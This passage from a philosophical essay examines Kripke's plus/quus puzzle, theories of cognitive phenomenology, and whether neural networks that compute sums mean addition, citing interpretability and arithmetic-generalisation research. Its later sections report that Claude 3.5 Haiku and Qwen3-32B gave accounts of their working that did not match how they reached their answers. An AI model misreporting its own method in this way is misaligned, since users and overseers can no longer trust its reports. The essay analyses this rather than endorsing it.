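- *People experience meanings such as addition.* Some believers in cognitive phenomenology think that it only helps to determine content, or that it belongs to attitudes such as judging and wondering. It is enough for the argument that Mary learns *some* new fact about the man's cognitive experience.
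- *Mary learns that he does not experience quus.* Facts about the experience he has do not exclude a further experience. Physicalists face the same problem with ghosts, because no list of physical facts implies that there are none. One can avoid this complication by telling Mary at each stage to assume that her list is complete.

The argument improves further if Mary knows everything about the man's *sensory* experience from the start. It then needs only two premises: that Mary knows all the physical and sensory facts about the man, and that she learns something more when she gains access to his cognitive experience. It follows that some facts about cognitive experience are neither physical nor sensory.

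These changes strengthen the case against physicalism, at least for people who already accept cognitive phenomenology. But the revised argument is no longer about addition. Mary might learn only what it is like for the man to judge something, and still not know which function he has in mind. Giving her more knowledge also makes Goff's original claim about quus less certain. If she knows how the man uses "plus", how he learned it and which functions are most natural, then on Lewis's theory she can work out that he means addition.

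### A headache and an infinite function

Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is an experience with its own special quality. If you had a certain kind of headache whenever you thought of the "+" sign, the headache would not give you a reason to answer 125 rather than 5 when you were first asked for 68 + 57. An inner quality does not by itself determine which answers to new questions are right.

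Defenders of cognitive phenomenology reply that a headache is the wrong comparison. Headaches may not be about anything, but a visual experience of a tomato seems to be about something red and round. If an experience can be about roundness by its own nature, perhaps another can be about addition. This is a fair answer to the headache example, but it leaves open how a brief experience could single out one function among the infinitely many that agree on every sum the person will ever do. Someone looking at a tomato can see its shape, but the sum of a pair of trillion-digit numbers does not appear in anyone's experience of thinking "plus".

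Perhaps the experience presents a rule, such as the two equations that define addition, and not the individual values. The equations select addition only if "every number" has its usual range, so the experience would also have to fix that range. Alternatively, the experience may be about addition by its nature, with no further explanation. Kripke's sceptic asked for a fact that makes 125 the right answer, and this would be one. But the theory would then assume, rather than explain, that the experience is about addition and not some other function.

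It would also be hard for someone to know which experience she is having. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) imagines that Karl does a sum as usual, except that this once his ordinary cognitive experience is replaced by one about a version of quus. Nothing else about him changes, including his other thoughts and how he would use "plus" in any situation. If cognitive experience fixes content independently of everything else, Karl has had a thought about quus. Goff accepts that such cases are possible, and says that they seem impossible only because the laws of nature exclude them and they are hard to imagine. Pautz answers that you could then be sure that you were having *this* experience without being sure that it was about addition. This is a serious problem for the theory, which was attractive partly because people seem to know what they are thinking.

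Pautz also describes a series of mathematical sentences that starts with "2 is greater than 1" and "2 + 2 = 4" and goes on to very large numbers, imaginary numbers and complicated functions. You understand them all, in that you could explain them with some effort. But it is hard to believe that you experience the exact content of the last ones as you read them. If the words had meant something slightly different, reading them would have felt the same. Presumably your understanding of these later sentences consists in what you can do with them. A defender of cognitive phenomenology has to say where in the series the special experiences stop, and no place stands out. If abilities are enough for understanding the later sentences, they may be enough for understanding "2 + 2 = 4".

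Pautz uses an analogy to explain why it seems that nobody could have your exact experience of reading "2 + 2 = 4" without understanding it. Suppose you enter a room and see some old friends. Someone who knew nothing about them could have the same experience, including the sense of familiarity, though this may seem impossible. What you know about your friends comes to mind so easily that it seems to be part of the experience. He thinks the same is true of the meanings of familiar words. This makes introspection a weaker reason to believe in experiences of meaning, but does not prove that there are none.

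### Experiences without their usual surroundings

Believers in cognitive experiences also need to explain what produces them, and Pautz presents two options. They could identify the experience of thinking about addition with some complicated disposition, but then the finitude problem returns, even if the disposition has a feel. Or they could identify it with a brain state. Pautz later objected that one can describe a brain state completely by saying which neurons fire, when and how strongly, without mentioning numbers, while the thought is by its nature true only if 68 plus 57 is 125. This objection is not conclusive, because one can also describe a glass of H₂O completely without using the word "water", even though H₂O is water.

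If the experience is neither a disposition nor a brain state, some law must connect it with the brain. Under such a law, whenever a brain is in a certain state, its owner has an experience about addition and not about quus. Pautz thinks that this view would require a great many such laws, and that they would be arbitrary, because no pattern of firing neurons has more to do with addition than with quus. His own theory also needs unexplained laws, since he does not think that sensory experience reduces to anything physical. But he hopes that a few general laws can cover the sensory cases, whereas cognitive experience would require many more. This comparison is reasonable, though it depends on how systematic the laws of sensory experience turn out to be.

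In another objection, Pautz imagines the brain state occurring without its usual role. For a few seconds, a baby's brain contains the state that accompanies your thought that two plus two is four. The baby cannot count, and nothing else about it changes. Pautz thinks it would be absurd to say that the baby is thinking about arithmetic, because that requires the concept of addition, which requires abilities the baby lacks.

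Goff and Uriah Kriegel accept that an even stranger case is possible, in which an isolated brain has a single experience, the thought that 68 plus 57 is 125, and could never have any other. Pautz replies that nobody can have concepts of numbers without being able to experience a number of things, such as two marbles or three musical notes. Michelle Montague and Charles Siewert agree with him that thoughts cannot occur in such isolation. On their view, cognitive experiences are distinct from a person's abilities but cannot exist without them. This avoids the baby case but leaves unexplained why these experiences require abilities when an experience of red does not. Elijah Chudnoff offers a general principle, that no part of a person's experience could be the same if the whole were different. Pautz thinks this is too weak to explain specific connections, such as the one between thinking about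 sums and being able to count.

The duplicates without cognitive phenomenology also count against the claim that such phenomenology is *necessary* for determinate arithmetic. Pautz supposes that they have all our experiences of counting, seeing numerals and talking to themselves, and that they use "plus" exactly as we do. If someone suggested they meant quus, they would protest as we would. Everything they and others can observe suggests their arithmetical thoughts are as determinate as ours. Horgan replies that such people might only manipulate symbols without understanding them.

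Pautz responds by describing how a person, Karl, could acquire arithmetic gradually. Karl first sees three shells and makes necklaces with three shells each. He then learns to indicate numbers by pointing to parts of his body, so that pointing at his big toe means 29. Later he learns numerals and words such as "plus". At each stage he sees new symbols and becomes better at using them, but it is hard to identify a stage at which he would also need a wholly new kind of experience. This is a good reply to Horgan, but it supports only the comparative claim that the duplicates' thoughts are as determinate as ours. If that claim is true, cognitive phenomenology is not responsible for the difference between addition and quus, but their thoughts and ours might still both be less determinate than people suppose.

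### Brief contents and intuitions

In Angela Mendelovici's version of the theory, the content a person experiences in thinking is often brief and simple, and need not include everything they take themselves to be thinking. Much of the richer content we ascribe to the thought is *derived*, meaning that the thought has it because the thinker takes the brief content to stand for something more, as they would show if they had to spell out what they meant. For example, someone thinking about prime numbers may experience very little but be ready to explain that a prime has exactly two divisors.

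This fits the series of mathematical sentences better than the view that people experience the full meaning of each one. But spelling out a meaning is also a finite activity. A person asked what she means by "plus" may mention counting two heaps together or give the two equations. Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret these explanations just as he reinterpreted "count". Mendelovici can stop him only if the simple contents at the end of the process rule out deviant readings. If those contents are close to perception, as Pautz suggests they might be, they will probably concern small collections, for which plus and quus give the same results.

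Chudnoff argues that mathematical intuitions can make people aware of abstract objects, much as seeing can make them aware of physical ones. In his view, someone having such an intuition feels strongly that something is true and also seems to be aware of what makes it true. He does not require the abstract object to cause the intuition, so the fact that numbers cause nothing is not an immediate objection.

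This could matter for quus, because people have intuitions about general laws as well as particular sums. With three heaps of marbles in a row, it seems evident that joining the middle heap first to the left one or first to the right one gives the same total, whatever the sizes of the heaps. This law about grouping is false of quus. If the law is really present in the intuition, and covers heaps of every size, the intuition excludes every version of quus.

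But a mental picture shows only small heaps, or vague ones. Chudnoff holds that thoughts and images together make up an intuition, so the generality can come from the thought that accompanies the picture. But that thought must already be about heaps of *every* size, and its content is what the theory was supposed to explain. Chudnoff may be right about how people come to *know* the law once they can think it. As an account of content, his proposal also uses the abstract objects to help explain what people are aware of, which Warren and Waxman's restriction forbids.

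### From three shells to 167

Pautz agrees that consciousness is essential to determinate content, but rejects special experiences of meaning. His alternative has four stages, which he illustrates by imagining that Karl's life spans human history.

Karl starts with sensory experiences of colours, shapes, movements, bodily feelings and his own actions. These experiences have content because of their own nature, but they do not represent large numbers or functions.

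*Beliefs without language.* As in Williams's theory, Karl has whatever beliefs and desires make best sense of him, given his experiences and what he is disposed to do. Suppose he repeatedly lays three shells on the ground and strings them into a necklace. His experience gives him a reason to believe that there are three shells, so on the interpretation that makes him most rational, he has this belief and wants necklaces of three shells.

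Suppose that a mechanism in Karl's brain makes him wave his arms when, and only when, he faces a pile of exactly 167 shells. One interpretation is that he believes there are 167 shells and wants to wave at piles of 167. Another is that he mistakenly believes there are 168 and wants to wave at piles of 168. Both explain what he does. The pile does not look to him like 167 shells rather than 168, so his experience gives him no reason for either belief, and neither interpretation makes him more rational than the other. Pautz concludes that Karl has no determinate belief about the exact number.

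A tracking theory could easily give a different result, because the state the mechanism produces covaries perfectly with piles of 167 and could even have the function of doing so. Pautz thinks this counts against the theory, since Karl himself has no way of thinking about such a number. Pautz's conclusion fits fairly well with the evidence that people match larger quantities exactly only as far as they can count. Someone without number words could still match 167 shells with notches on a bone, but Pautz would probably treat the notches as a simple language, as he treats pointing to parts of the body.

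*The meanings of words.* Karl's community then invents number words. The first few get their meanings from beliefs that people could already have, such as the belief that there are three shells. For the others, speakers intend each new word in the counting sequence to refer to the next number. Eventually they develop numerals and the sign "+". Their dispositions to use "+" cover finitely many sums and include mistakes. Pautz says that "+" means addition because the simplest rule that fits this use is to accept "x + y = z" if and only if z stands for the number equal to x plus y.

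Karl can now believe that there are 167 shells, or that 68 plus 57 is 125, by understanding and accepting sentences with those meanings. Here the meaning of the sentence comes before his ability to have the belief, whereas his belief that there were three shells came before the meaning of the sentence that expresses it.

The theory explains why people might need language for exact thoughts about larger numbers, which a theory of special cognitive experiences leaves unexplained. If thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125 were just an experience, it would be unclear why someone could not have it before learning any words. The theory also allows understanding to come in degrees, as it seems to in a child who is still learning to add.

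### Where the choice of function is made

In this account, experience gives words for the smallest numbers their content and rules out some strange interpretations of everything a person thinks. Williams feared that people's names for each other might refer to numbers if physics turned out to be complicated enough. Pautz answers that someone who sees a square table has a reason to believe there is something square in front of her. Her experience gives her no similar reason to believe some unrelated claim about numbers, so an interpretation that credits her with only such beliefs makes her quite irrational.

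However, Karl's experiences of shells, numerals and finished sums fit both addition and quus, and so does his use of "+". Addition is selected by the preference for the simplest rule, so Pautz's explanation of how people come to mean addition faces the difficulties about measuring naturalness.

In his earlier version of the theory, Pautz hoped to derive the preference for natural functions from facts about evidence. He suggested that the correct interpretation favours addition over quus just as evidence about emeralds favours green over grue. The analogy is weaker than it looks because green and grue lead to different predictions about the next emerald, while whatever supports "two plus two is four" seems to support "two quus two is four" as well. The difference appears only in general beliefs, such as the law about grouping, which require "all numbers" to have its usual range.

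Similarly, speakers intend the next numeral to refer to the next number, but the case of the twins Fran and Jan showed that this does not settle how the list of numerals continues. If speakers' idea of the next number already excludes loops, much of the structure of arithmetic is in place before they have words for it. If it does not, simplicity has to determine both the sequence of numbers and the function. Pautz mentions that people might have beliefs about the next number before they have language, but small collections of shells do not seem enough to determine what "next" means for every number.

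Williams's theory suggests that a naturalist can accept these stages without accepting that sensory experience is irreducible, since it combines a similar account of belief with a tracking theory of perception. Pautz objects with a case in which every black object has a red object sealed inside it, and a fast chemical process keeps the two colours linked. When Karl's ancestors saw such an object, their brains responded to the outer black and, through it, to the inner red. A tracking theory may not settle which colour Karl's visual state represents. Pautz thinks there must be a fact about whether Karl's experience is blackish or reddish, so something other than tracking must determine it.

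That is a strong objection to tracking theories of *experience*. But whichever colour Karl sees, he can still see three objects and learn to count them. The later stages need perception to supply definite contents about small collections, and a tracking theory may provide those even if it fails for colour. Pautz would reject this version, because he holds that nothing without conscious experience could understand a word like "167". A naturalist who disagrees can still use his explanation of larger numbers and of "+", which relies mainly on language and simplicity.

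## Whether networks that compute arithmetic mean addition

If language and simplicity largely determine what people mean by "+", an artificial neural network that uses arithmetical language might mean addition too. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gradually changes the weights so that the network's outputs get closer to the correct ones. Nobody writes in a rule for adding. Researchers can read every weight, repeat any computation and interfere with it halfway, which they cannot do with a brain. In a few cases, they have worked out how a network adds.

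### Addition as rotation

The best-known early case is a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more. The right output for 68 and 57, for example, is 125 − 113 = 12. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of inputs and tested it on the rest.

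The network adds by turning dials. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a turn further round than the number before. Turning this dial by the angle for 68 and then by the angle for 57 leaves it at the angle for 12. The network then gives each possible answer c a score,

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The score is highest when c is the sum modulo 113. One dial would be unreliable, because numbers 8 apart are in almost the same position on it (8 × 14 = 112, nearly a full turn). The network therefore uses five dials with different steps and adds up the scores. On the dial with steps of 35/113, numbers 8 apart are almost opposite each other. When the researchers removed the five frequencies that correspond to these dials, the network did no better than chance. Removing the others slightly improved its performance.

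The finitude problem does not arise here, since one can check all 12,769 pairs. But a complete table of answers doesn't determine which numbers the network's symbols stand for. The network receives each number as one of 113 arbitrary symbols. Suppose the symbol labelled 1 stands for 2, the one labelled 2 stands for 4, and so on, doubling every number modulo 113. Every output is still correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The same is true of multiplying by any other number from 1 to 112, so the table fits 112 readings, and the only basis for choosing one is how the researchers labelled the symbols.

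The same mechanism can also carry out a different operation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113 by adding exponents. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 in this arithmetic. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. One can therefore describe the network as multiplying the numbers or as adding their exponents, much as one can relabel the four-bit adder.

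Nanda and colleagues followed how the first network learned. It soon memorised the answers for the pairs in its training set, but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The dials had been developing gradually before that, and the last stage of training removed the memorised answers. Training included a penalty on large weights, and without a penalty of this kind, the rise in accuracy did not happen. Networks need not all compute this function in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that different training settings lead to different circuits.

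### Two-digit sums in language models

Language models learn arithmetic mainly from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized ones on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. All three represent a number by its position on a kind of helix. The helix combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further on, with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds 68 and 57 roughly as follows:

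1. It converts each number into a position on the helix.
2. Components called attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of the network, copy both positions to the end of the text, where the answer has to appear.
3. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the position for the sum. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 8 and 7 give 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, 68 and 57 give 25. The line distinguishes 125 from 25.
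4. Layers 19 to 27 turn this position into an answer.

The researchers tested this account by giving GPT-J a sum and replacing its internal state for the first number with the point on the helix for a different number. This pushed the model towards the answer for the new number almost as strongly as inserting its real internal state for that number. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the order is in the network and not just in the researchers' description.

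The account is incomplete. Other researchers, whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, hold that these models use a collection of rules of thumb rather than a definite algorithm. GPT-J also appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, with a sharp change at 100. Its mechanism responds to the size of a number, whereas a person adding in columns treats every column alike, but this difference does not make GPT-J a quus machine.

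*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the total, and the other finds its last digit. In the fuller account on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, the first path yields "near 92" and the second yields "ends in 5", which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

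The mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's explanations as evidence of its method. But people also do small sums in ways they cannot describe, and some would say they used the schoolbook method when they had remembered the answer, so the mismatch is a poor reason to deny that the model means addition. Even an accurate report would not settle what "plus" means, because Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret the stated method.

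How widely the model uses the mechanism is more relevant. The component that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active in sums, but also in tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When researchers replaced this component with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. So the mechanism helps the model wherever one quantity is the sum of two others, even without a "+" sign, much as a person who understands addition can apply it to marbles and to years.

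### Sums longer than the training examples

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's challenge to language models. A model's training examples correspond to the sums a person has already done. If the model then does well on new sums of the same length, it has only passed another finite test, which many functions besides addition would also pass.

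Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on addition, which means that they trained ready-made models further on this one task. Each model saw 50,000 sums of numbers up to a certain length. The researchers then tested it on longer ones and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Some of their results are:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that range | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
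|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The column labels show which digits belong in the same column, but not how to add or carry. They improve the model's accuracy by constraining how it generalizes from the examples. Barman and colleagues conclude that the examples alone do not convey the rule, and that researchers should test whether models can form general rules and apply them repeatedly.

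The collapse is striking, but Kripke's problem would remain without it. His sceptic allows that a person may answer every sum she will ever meet correctly, and still asks why she means plus. If these models had kept adding perfectly at 50 digits, the sceptic would have proposed a rival function that differs from addition only on longer numbers. Wrong answers also do not show that a model means something other than addition, since a pupil can know what addition is and still get long sums wrong. They do show that these models lack the general ability to add that a dispositional theory would rely on.

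Some of the failures may come from difficulty with long numbers rather than with addition. In an experiment in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers trained a model called Mamba on five-digit sums. In one version, the model only had to copy the two numbers into a command for a calculator. It did this perfectly for five-digit numbers but showed little or no ability to do it for longer ones. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate difficulty with long numerals from difficulty with the procedure.

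They also gave larger models, without fine-tuning, an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write down every step. With its longer reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B gave the right total for 90 per cent of five-digit sums but only 39 per cent of 35-digit ones. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote down a 0 for every digit, so that its record ended at 100,000, and then gave the correct total, 96,460. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, it evidently had some other way of reaching the answer.

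### With working, and with code

These results come from small models under particular conditions and may not hold for the strongest systems. The accuracy of models from 2025 depended heavily on whether they could work a sum out before answering. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on numbers of 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could write and run code. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 98.4 per cent of additions right when it reasoned at length first and 76.6 per cent with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek v3.1 got 92.4 per cent right with reasoning and 74.6 per cent without.

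Newer models seem to do much better. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, models had to multiply numbers of up to nine digits, which is harder than adding them. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 questions correctly. The test is too small to show where their limits are.

Other recent work suggests that some models still add differently from people. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a language model from different stages of training. The models got nearly all sums right when a carry ran through every column, though many people would find these sums the most tiring. Accuracy was lowest, between 65.6 and 73.8 per cent, when the digits only looked as if they would produce a long carry. A person working from right to left would have no special trouble with those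 sums, so the models probably respond partly to how the whole sum looks.

Most of these difficulties disappear when a model can run code. In Python, `x+y` gives the exact sum of any two whole numbers that fit in the computer's memory, so the model only has to copy the numbers correctly and run the command. People also do better with tools. Few can add two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper, and anyone with a calculator that shows enough digits can do it in seconds. It is unfair to judge a model by its unaided answers but people by what they can do with a pencil.

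### From sums to theorems

Answering sums, however long, covers only particular cases. Current AI systems also write general proofs in large numbers, and a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, confirms that they are correct. The law about grouping sums is an easy example. Using the two equations that define addition, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), a system can prove that (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z):

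1. If z is 0, both sides equal x + y.
2. Suppose that the law holds for some number z. Then (x + y) + S(z) = S((x + y) + z) = S(x + (y + z)) = x + S(y + z) = x + (y + S(z)), so it also holds for the next number.
3. By induction, it holds for every z.

In step 2, the second equality uses the supposition, and the others use the second equation. The proof takes a few lines and covers numbers far too large for the system to add. So a model that makes mistakes with 50-digit numbers can still have a correct view about all numbers.

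This wider inferential role rules out many interpretations that sums alone leave open. If "every number" has its usual range, "+" cannot mean quus with any boundary, because the grouping law is false of quus. It also cannot mean addition modulo 113, or the operation of a processor that starts again from 0 when a total is too large, because the system can prove that 0 is not the successor of any number. A proof that every two numbers have a sum rules out functions that are undefined past some point. Numerals that loop or end would also conflict with the system's theorems.

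Other deviant readings remain. Swapping 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ + 1 throughout leaves every theorem true. A proof checker's induction rule is open-ended, like the induction people use, so it does not exclude extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. And if the checker's axioms are consistent, they leave some arithmetical sentences undecided. But any reading that fits the system's proofs also fits the same proofs written by people, so none of this is a reason to treat the system differently from people.

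A better reason for doubt is that a system's proofs about addition might be unconnected to how it adds. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models gave different answers to a + b and b + a in up to 20 per cent of cases, and that their accuracy fell to 7.5 per cent or less when digits were replaced with unfamiliar symbols. A person who has proved that order makes no difference, and then gets different totals for 68 + 57 and 57 + 68, concludes that at least one is wrong. If a system does the same and corrects the mistake, its proofs bear on what "+" means when it adds. If it doesn't recognise the conflict, proving theorems looks more like a skill separate from adding.

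### What training selects

Suppose a system passes this test. It answers short sums directly, uses code for long ones and writes proofs for a checker. When one of its answers conflicts with a theorem, it looks for the mistake. Each theory of content should imply either that this system means addition or that it doesn't.

Causal theories do no better with networks than with people. Numbers do not cause a network's internal states, which respond to numerals and patterns in text, just as a person's thoughts of 6,857 usually come from numerals. The main difference is that people can see that there are three eggs, which gives the smallest number words some content that does not depend on language. A network that works only with text cannot do this, but it can count the lines in a file, and one connected to a camera can respond to eggs. A causal theorist who concludes that a network cannot think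 about 6,857 must conclude the same about people.

On a theory like Millikan's, whether a network means addition depends on whether training gives a mechanism the function of adding. Training resembles natural selection in that a mechanism persists because its earlier outputs were right. In the network that added modulo 113, both the memorised list and the dials produced right answers for the training pairs, but training kept only the dials. It would presumably also have worked against dials with a special exception for one unseen pair, since the exception would have needed extra weights. The preference for a simple rule here comes from the penalty on large weights, which helped cause the network to have this mechanism, so it is more than a way of choosing between descriptions of the past.

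That explains what the network does, but not what it is supposed to do. A standard of correctness still requires Millikan's claim that the network's purpose is to follow whatever rule best explains its past successes. This purpose is less clear for language models, which first learn to predict text. If a text contains a wrong sum, this training rewards the model for repeating it. So the function of the model's arithmetical mechanisms may at first be to produce what people write, and people do not write answers to sums that are too long for them. Later training on problems with checked answers rewards correct totals, whatever people tend to write, which makes addition a better candidate for their function.

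The same worry applies to children. A pupil may get praise for copying her teacher's mistakes, but few would conclude that by "plus" she means "whatever my teacher says". Her lessons, like the system's training, cover finitely many sums. In both cases, the history supports addition over a quus that differs from it only for very large numbers, but only because addition gives the simpler explanation. Someone who accepts that explanation for people has little reason to reject it for the system, unless the function has to come from natural selection.

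### Abilities and simplicity

A dispositional theorist will look at what the system would answer. Warren requires a person to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. Without writing out its working or running code, a language model may fail this requirement for long numbers, but so do people without paper. With code, the system meets it for any numbers that fit in memory. An accountant who leaves every sum to a spreadsheet still means addition by "plus", so a model that leaves the adding to a Python program may mean it too. Presumably the accountant means addition because she knows what she is asking for and would notice if the total were absurd or broke a general law, and the system can do this as well.

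A person adds two digits the same way however far along the sum she is, which is a fairly strong reason to think that she would still be adding at the trillionth column. Transformers, however, keep track of positions in a text, and this evidently affected how Qwen3-0.6B added. Column labels alone raised its accuracy from 0 to 34 per cent on sums three or four digits longer than its examples. The argument therefore does not carry over to the plain model, but it does apply to a loop in a program, which does the same thing at every step, and so to the system when it writes and runs one.

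The system will eventually run out of memory, and Kripke would ask why this counts as an interruption and not as part of the function it computes. An engineer can answer that the same program would keep going on a larger computer. This is a better answer than any about enlarging a human brain, because engineers do move programs to larger computers. But no computer has unlimited memory, so a theorist still has to idealise, as with people.

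Lewis's theory most clearly supports the view that the system means addition. On this theory, what someone means by "plus" depends on how they use it and on which functions are natural, not on what they are made of. If the system's use fits addition and a distant quus equally well, "plus" means addition, because addition is more natural. The theory is harder to apply to small models that fail just beyond their training range. A function that matched all their wrong answers would probably need an enormous description, which would make it less natural. But "the sum of numbers up to 15 digits, and nothing beyond" is short and fits a model trained on 15 digits about as well as addition does. A person who gives up on long sums raises the same problem, but she does not produce wrong answers, and she would accept a correction.

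If we measure simplicity by what is simple for the user, humans and machines might mean different functions by "plus", because different methods are simple for them. Rotation makes addition modulo 113 easy for one small network, and using circles that repeat every ten numbers may be easier for a language model than adding in columns. Two speakers could then mean different functions even if they gave the same answers and wrote the same proofs. That is hard to believe, which counts against measuring simplicity this way. On Lewis's objective ranking, a system's internal method makes no difference as long as it uses "plus" as we do.

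### A robot without experience

Theories that start from consciousness imply a different answer, at least if the system has no experiences. Graham, Horgan and Tienson hold that a system without any experience of thinking would have no determinate thoughts about addition, however well it proved theorems. Knowing which functions an artificial system can compute does not settle whether it is conscious.

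Pautz writes, "A robot with no experiences doesn't really understand any words," though he accepts that the robot's words may play inferential roles similar to ours. He argues that understanding "167" requires knowing what a number is, and that this requires the ability to experience a number of things, such as three marbles. His view does not require special experiences of meaning.

Pautz supports this with the case of Robot Karl, who behaves as Karl did before Karl had language but has no experiences. In his view, many interpretations of Robot Karl fit equally well, as long as his perceptions, beliefs and desires are reinterpreted together. Karl's experiences rule out most such interpretations of Karl, because they settle what he has evidence for. Robot Karl has only physical relations to things around him, and Pautz thinks none of these stands out as the one that settles his evidence.

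This reasoning is consistent with people meaning addition, since people have experiences, but it doesn't explain why they mean addition and not quus. On Pautz's staged theory, experience supplies small numbers and simplicity selects the function. So if the system lacks anything, it lacks understanding as a whole, not the fact that would exclude quus. His theory also allows the more limited claim that a system can print "68 plus 57 is 125" with its usual meaning without understanding or believing it, because the sentence gets that meaning from how a community uses it.

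Whether the robot understands anything depends on whether a physical relation could do what Pautz thinks only experience can do. Williams holds that a state with the function of responding to round things can give its owner evidence that something is round. If he is right, a robot that reliably detects three marbles, using mechanisms that have the function of doing so, might have evidence that there are three, and could then learn larger numbers from language. A system trained only on text would have less to start from. Pautz's objection about black and red objects concerns colour, so it has less force against a robot that counts.

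### Meaning borrowed from users

Another view is that the system's words have content only because people interpret them. This is *derived* content, the kind that numerals in a book have. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) quotes Stevan Harnad's statement that the meaning of a computer's symbols is "parasitic on the fact that the symbols have meaning for us". Harnad compares such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese.

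The dictionary comparison is persuasive for "horse", because definitions alone would never connect the word with horses. It is weaker for pure arithmetic. If mathematics is only about structure, as Benacerraf suggested, a dictionary that correctly related "zero", "successor" and "plus" to one another would leave out much less of their meaning. It would not explain how to count eggs or rule out nonstandard numbers, but no dictionary could rule those out for people either.

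The claim that content is derived seems right for a pocket calculator. It also seems right for the network that adds modulo 113, since only the researchers' labels select one of 112 readings. In a language model, however, nobody stipulated that a position on a helix should stand for 68. Researchers had to discover this by experiment, and users cannot change what the position stands for by agreeing to read the model's outputs differently. The model also processes the numeral "68" in dates, prices and code, so a deviant reading would have to fit all of these as well as a table of sums.

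Nunes and Antunes do not think that all machines must borrow their meanings from people, and they ask which kinds of program can understand and in what ways. On their account, symbols come to have meaning for a system when it encounters them in situations where they are relevant to its goals, including exchanges with other users of the language. A system that needs a correct total to finish a task, and finds out when the total is wrong, comes closer to this than one that only predicts text.

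Barman and colleagues argue that other speakers continually hold a person to the rule, whereas a model in a test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". This is true of tests, but people also use these systems for work and object to wrong totals, and developers use such failures when they train the next version. On Kripke's sceptical solution, a community may say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree with its own and are useful to rely on. A firm that trusts the system with its accounts could say the same of the system on those grounds. Kripke would not take this claim, or the same claim about a human bookkeeper, to report a hidden fact.

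The system learned "plus" from people, but so do children, who can go on to correct their teachers. If history, abilities, inferences and simplicity are enough to give an adult's "plus" its own content, a naturalist who calls the system's content borrowed has to say which of these the system lacks. The fact that people built the system does not by itself affect which totals would be correct.
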